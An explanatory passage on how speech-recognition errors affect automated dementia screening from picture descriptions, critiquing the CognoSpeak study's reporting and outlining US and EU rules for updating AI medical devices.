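The same method could work for picture descriptions. They have no examiner's score to use as a training target, but a network could learn to predict the classifier's score for the manual transcript instead. That would need paired transcripts from many speakers, which the test protocol would already provide.

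### Remedies and their costs

With matched training, the manufacturer has to transcribe all its labelled recordings again whenever the recogniser changes, then retrain and retest the classifier. It therefore needs permission to keep the audio as well as the text. The mixed results in *Beyond Manual Transcripts* mean that a good result with one recogniser does not guarantee a good result with the next.

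Combining several models takes little extra computing time, since most dementia classifiers run quickly. *Conformer Based Elderly Speech Recognition System for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2022) used a majority vote over classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. On text from speech recognition, the vote gave the correct label for 44 of 48 people (91.7%). The published precision of 95.8% fits the other figures only if it is actually the sensitivity. In that case, the vote detected 23 of 24 patients and mislabelled three healthy people. At those rates, the clinic of 1,000 people would get about 208 positive results, 46% of them correct.

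Averaging several models mainly reduces changes in classification caused by chance in training. It helps less with speech recognition errors, because every model gets the same transcript. If the recogniser leaves out the speaker's mention of the overflowing sink, all the models may shift towards "impaired".

An "uncertain" band around the threshold avoids giving a firm label to people who could easily flip. The paired transcripts show how wide the band should be. Suppose recognition errors raise scores by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.5. For a 5% chance of a flip, the margin must be

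0.05 + 1.64 × 0.10 = 0.21 below the threshold

1.64 × 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.11 above the threshold

The uncertain band would then run from 0.29 to 0.61, extending further below the threshold than above it because the errors tend to push scores up. If 300 out of 1,000 people score inside the band, the clinic needs another way to assess all 300. A study that leaves them out of its accuracy figures will make the tool look more accurate than it is.

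A clinic could record those people again and average the two scores. If the errors in the two recordings are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to about 0.07, but the average rise of 0.05 remains. A second recording in the same room with the same microphone may contain many of the same errors. Using a different picture would limit the effect of practice, but the classifier would need training and testing on that picture too.

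A person could check just the words that name the picture's contents. Kang and colleagues noticed that healthy speakers generally used about twice as many of these words as patients, and the speech recogniser got 14.3% of them wrong. A 100-word description with 20 picture words would therefore have about three errors to correct. The checker has to listen to the recording, because the transcript doesn't show where the recogniser missed a word such as "sink". At one minute per recording, checking 1,000 people would take about 17 hours, while checking only the 300 in the uncertain band would take five. The checker shouldn't know the classifier's score, and the classifier needs to be tested on the partly corrected transcripts.

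Finally, the manufacturer should fix the recogniser's version and retest before each update. It can keep a reference set of recordings, transcribe them with the old and new versions, and count how many of the classifier's labels flip. This doesn't require manual transcripts. With 457 recordings from different people, 14 flips or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the update changes less than 5% of labels. If the old labels were poor, a low flip rate means the new ones are too.

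Other software updates need the same test. Samanta cites earlier work in which the choice of speech-processing tools and feature-extraction software affected diagnostic accuracy.

### What CognoSpeak discloses

CognoSpeak is an online assessment that British researchers are trying out in general practices, memory clinics and people's homes. An on-screen character asks people about their weekend and schooldays, has them name animals for a minute, and shows them the Cookie Theft picture (Pahar, Tao and colleagues, 2025, *CognoSpeak*). More than 1,600 people had completed the assessment, but the published results cover only the 126 with manual transcripts. Of these, 12 had dementia, 51 had MCI and 63 were healthy.

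The best classifier, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, detected 51 of the 63 impaired people (81%) and correctly labelled 58 of the 63 healthy people (92.1%). The paper gives an accuracy of 83.3% for MCI and 80.4% for dementia, but the group sizes fit only if these figures are swapped, meaning the classifier detected 10 of 12 people with dementia and 41 of 51 with MCI. At these rates, screening 1,000 people, 10% of them impaired, would produce about 152 positive results, 53% of them correct.

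Pahar and colleagues don't report a word error rate or how many of the classifier's labels change with the transcript. It is also unclear which transcripts the classifier used. They report that the 126 people's recordings were manually transcribed, but their results table labels the text features "ASR", and a diagram shows a speech recogniser supplying them. If the classifier used manual transcripts, its accuracy could be lower in automatic use. If it used automatic ones, the published figures already include the effect of recognition errors. The researchers probably have both kinds of transcript for these people, so they could count how many labels change without making new recordings.

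The figures for recording quality don't settle the matter either. Pahar and colleagues describe the recordings as having very little noise, but report signal-to-noise ratios of around −83 decibels. That ratio would mean the noise was about 200 million times as powerful as the speech, so the figures must measure something else.

Healthy participants were also younger, with an average age of 59 compared with 70 for impaired participants, so some of the classifier's accuracy may come from differences between younger and older speakers. Every impaired participant who gave their ethnicity was white, so the results can't show how well the tool detects impairment in other ethnic groups. Ethnic minorities make up 12.6% of the larger group of 1,600, so it may be possible to test this later.

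Braun and colleagues' SKT studies used recordings from routine clinical practice and report much more about transcription. They give the word error rate for each task, and the 2025 study also breaks it down by diagnosis for the tasks with the most puzzling results.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, software intended to detect disease is generally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a new submission before a company makes a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. There is no general legal limit on word error rates or flip rates, so the company has to justify its own tests.

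Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed companies to get some changes authorised in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan", and changes that follow the authorised plan don't need a new submission. The FDA's non-binding guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for testing them, and their benefits and risks.

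The plan could include recogniser updates and specify the reference recordings and the maximum number of flips. But the company can follow such a plan only if it controls when the recogniser is updated, which it cannot do with an online recogniser that changes without notice.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance that suit its intended use. Article 15 of the 2024 AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, generally a change that the manufacturer hadn't planned for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

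These high-risk requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I of the Act, including medical devices. The European Commission's official timeline gives the same date. The 2 December 2027 start date applies to a different group of high-risk systems, listed in Annex III.

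A screening tool put on the market before the start date that applies to it falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the recogniser and retraining the classifier could count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may matter for tools sold to public health services.

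Manufacturers also have few official standards to work from. A system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development.

The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the political agreement of May 2026 kept AI medical devices under the high-risk rules. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted the requirements to apply through medical device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The amended Act lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law already provides equivalent protection.

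A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, don't apply directly (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* described the proposal as still under debate in September 2026.
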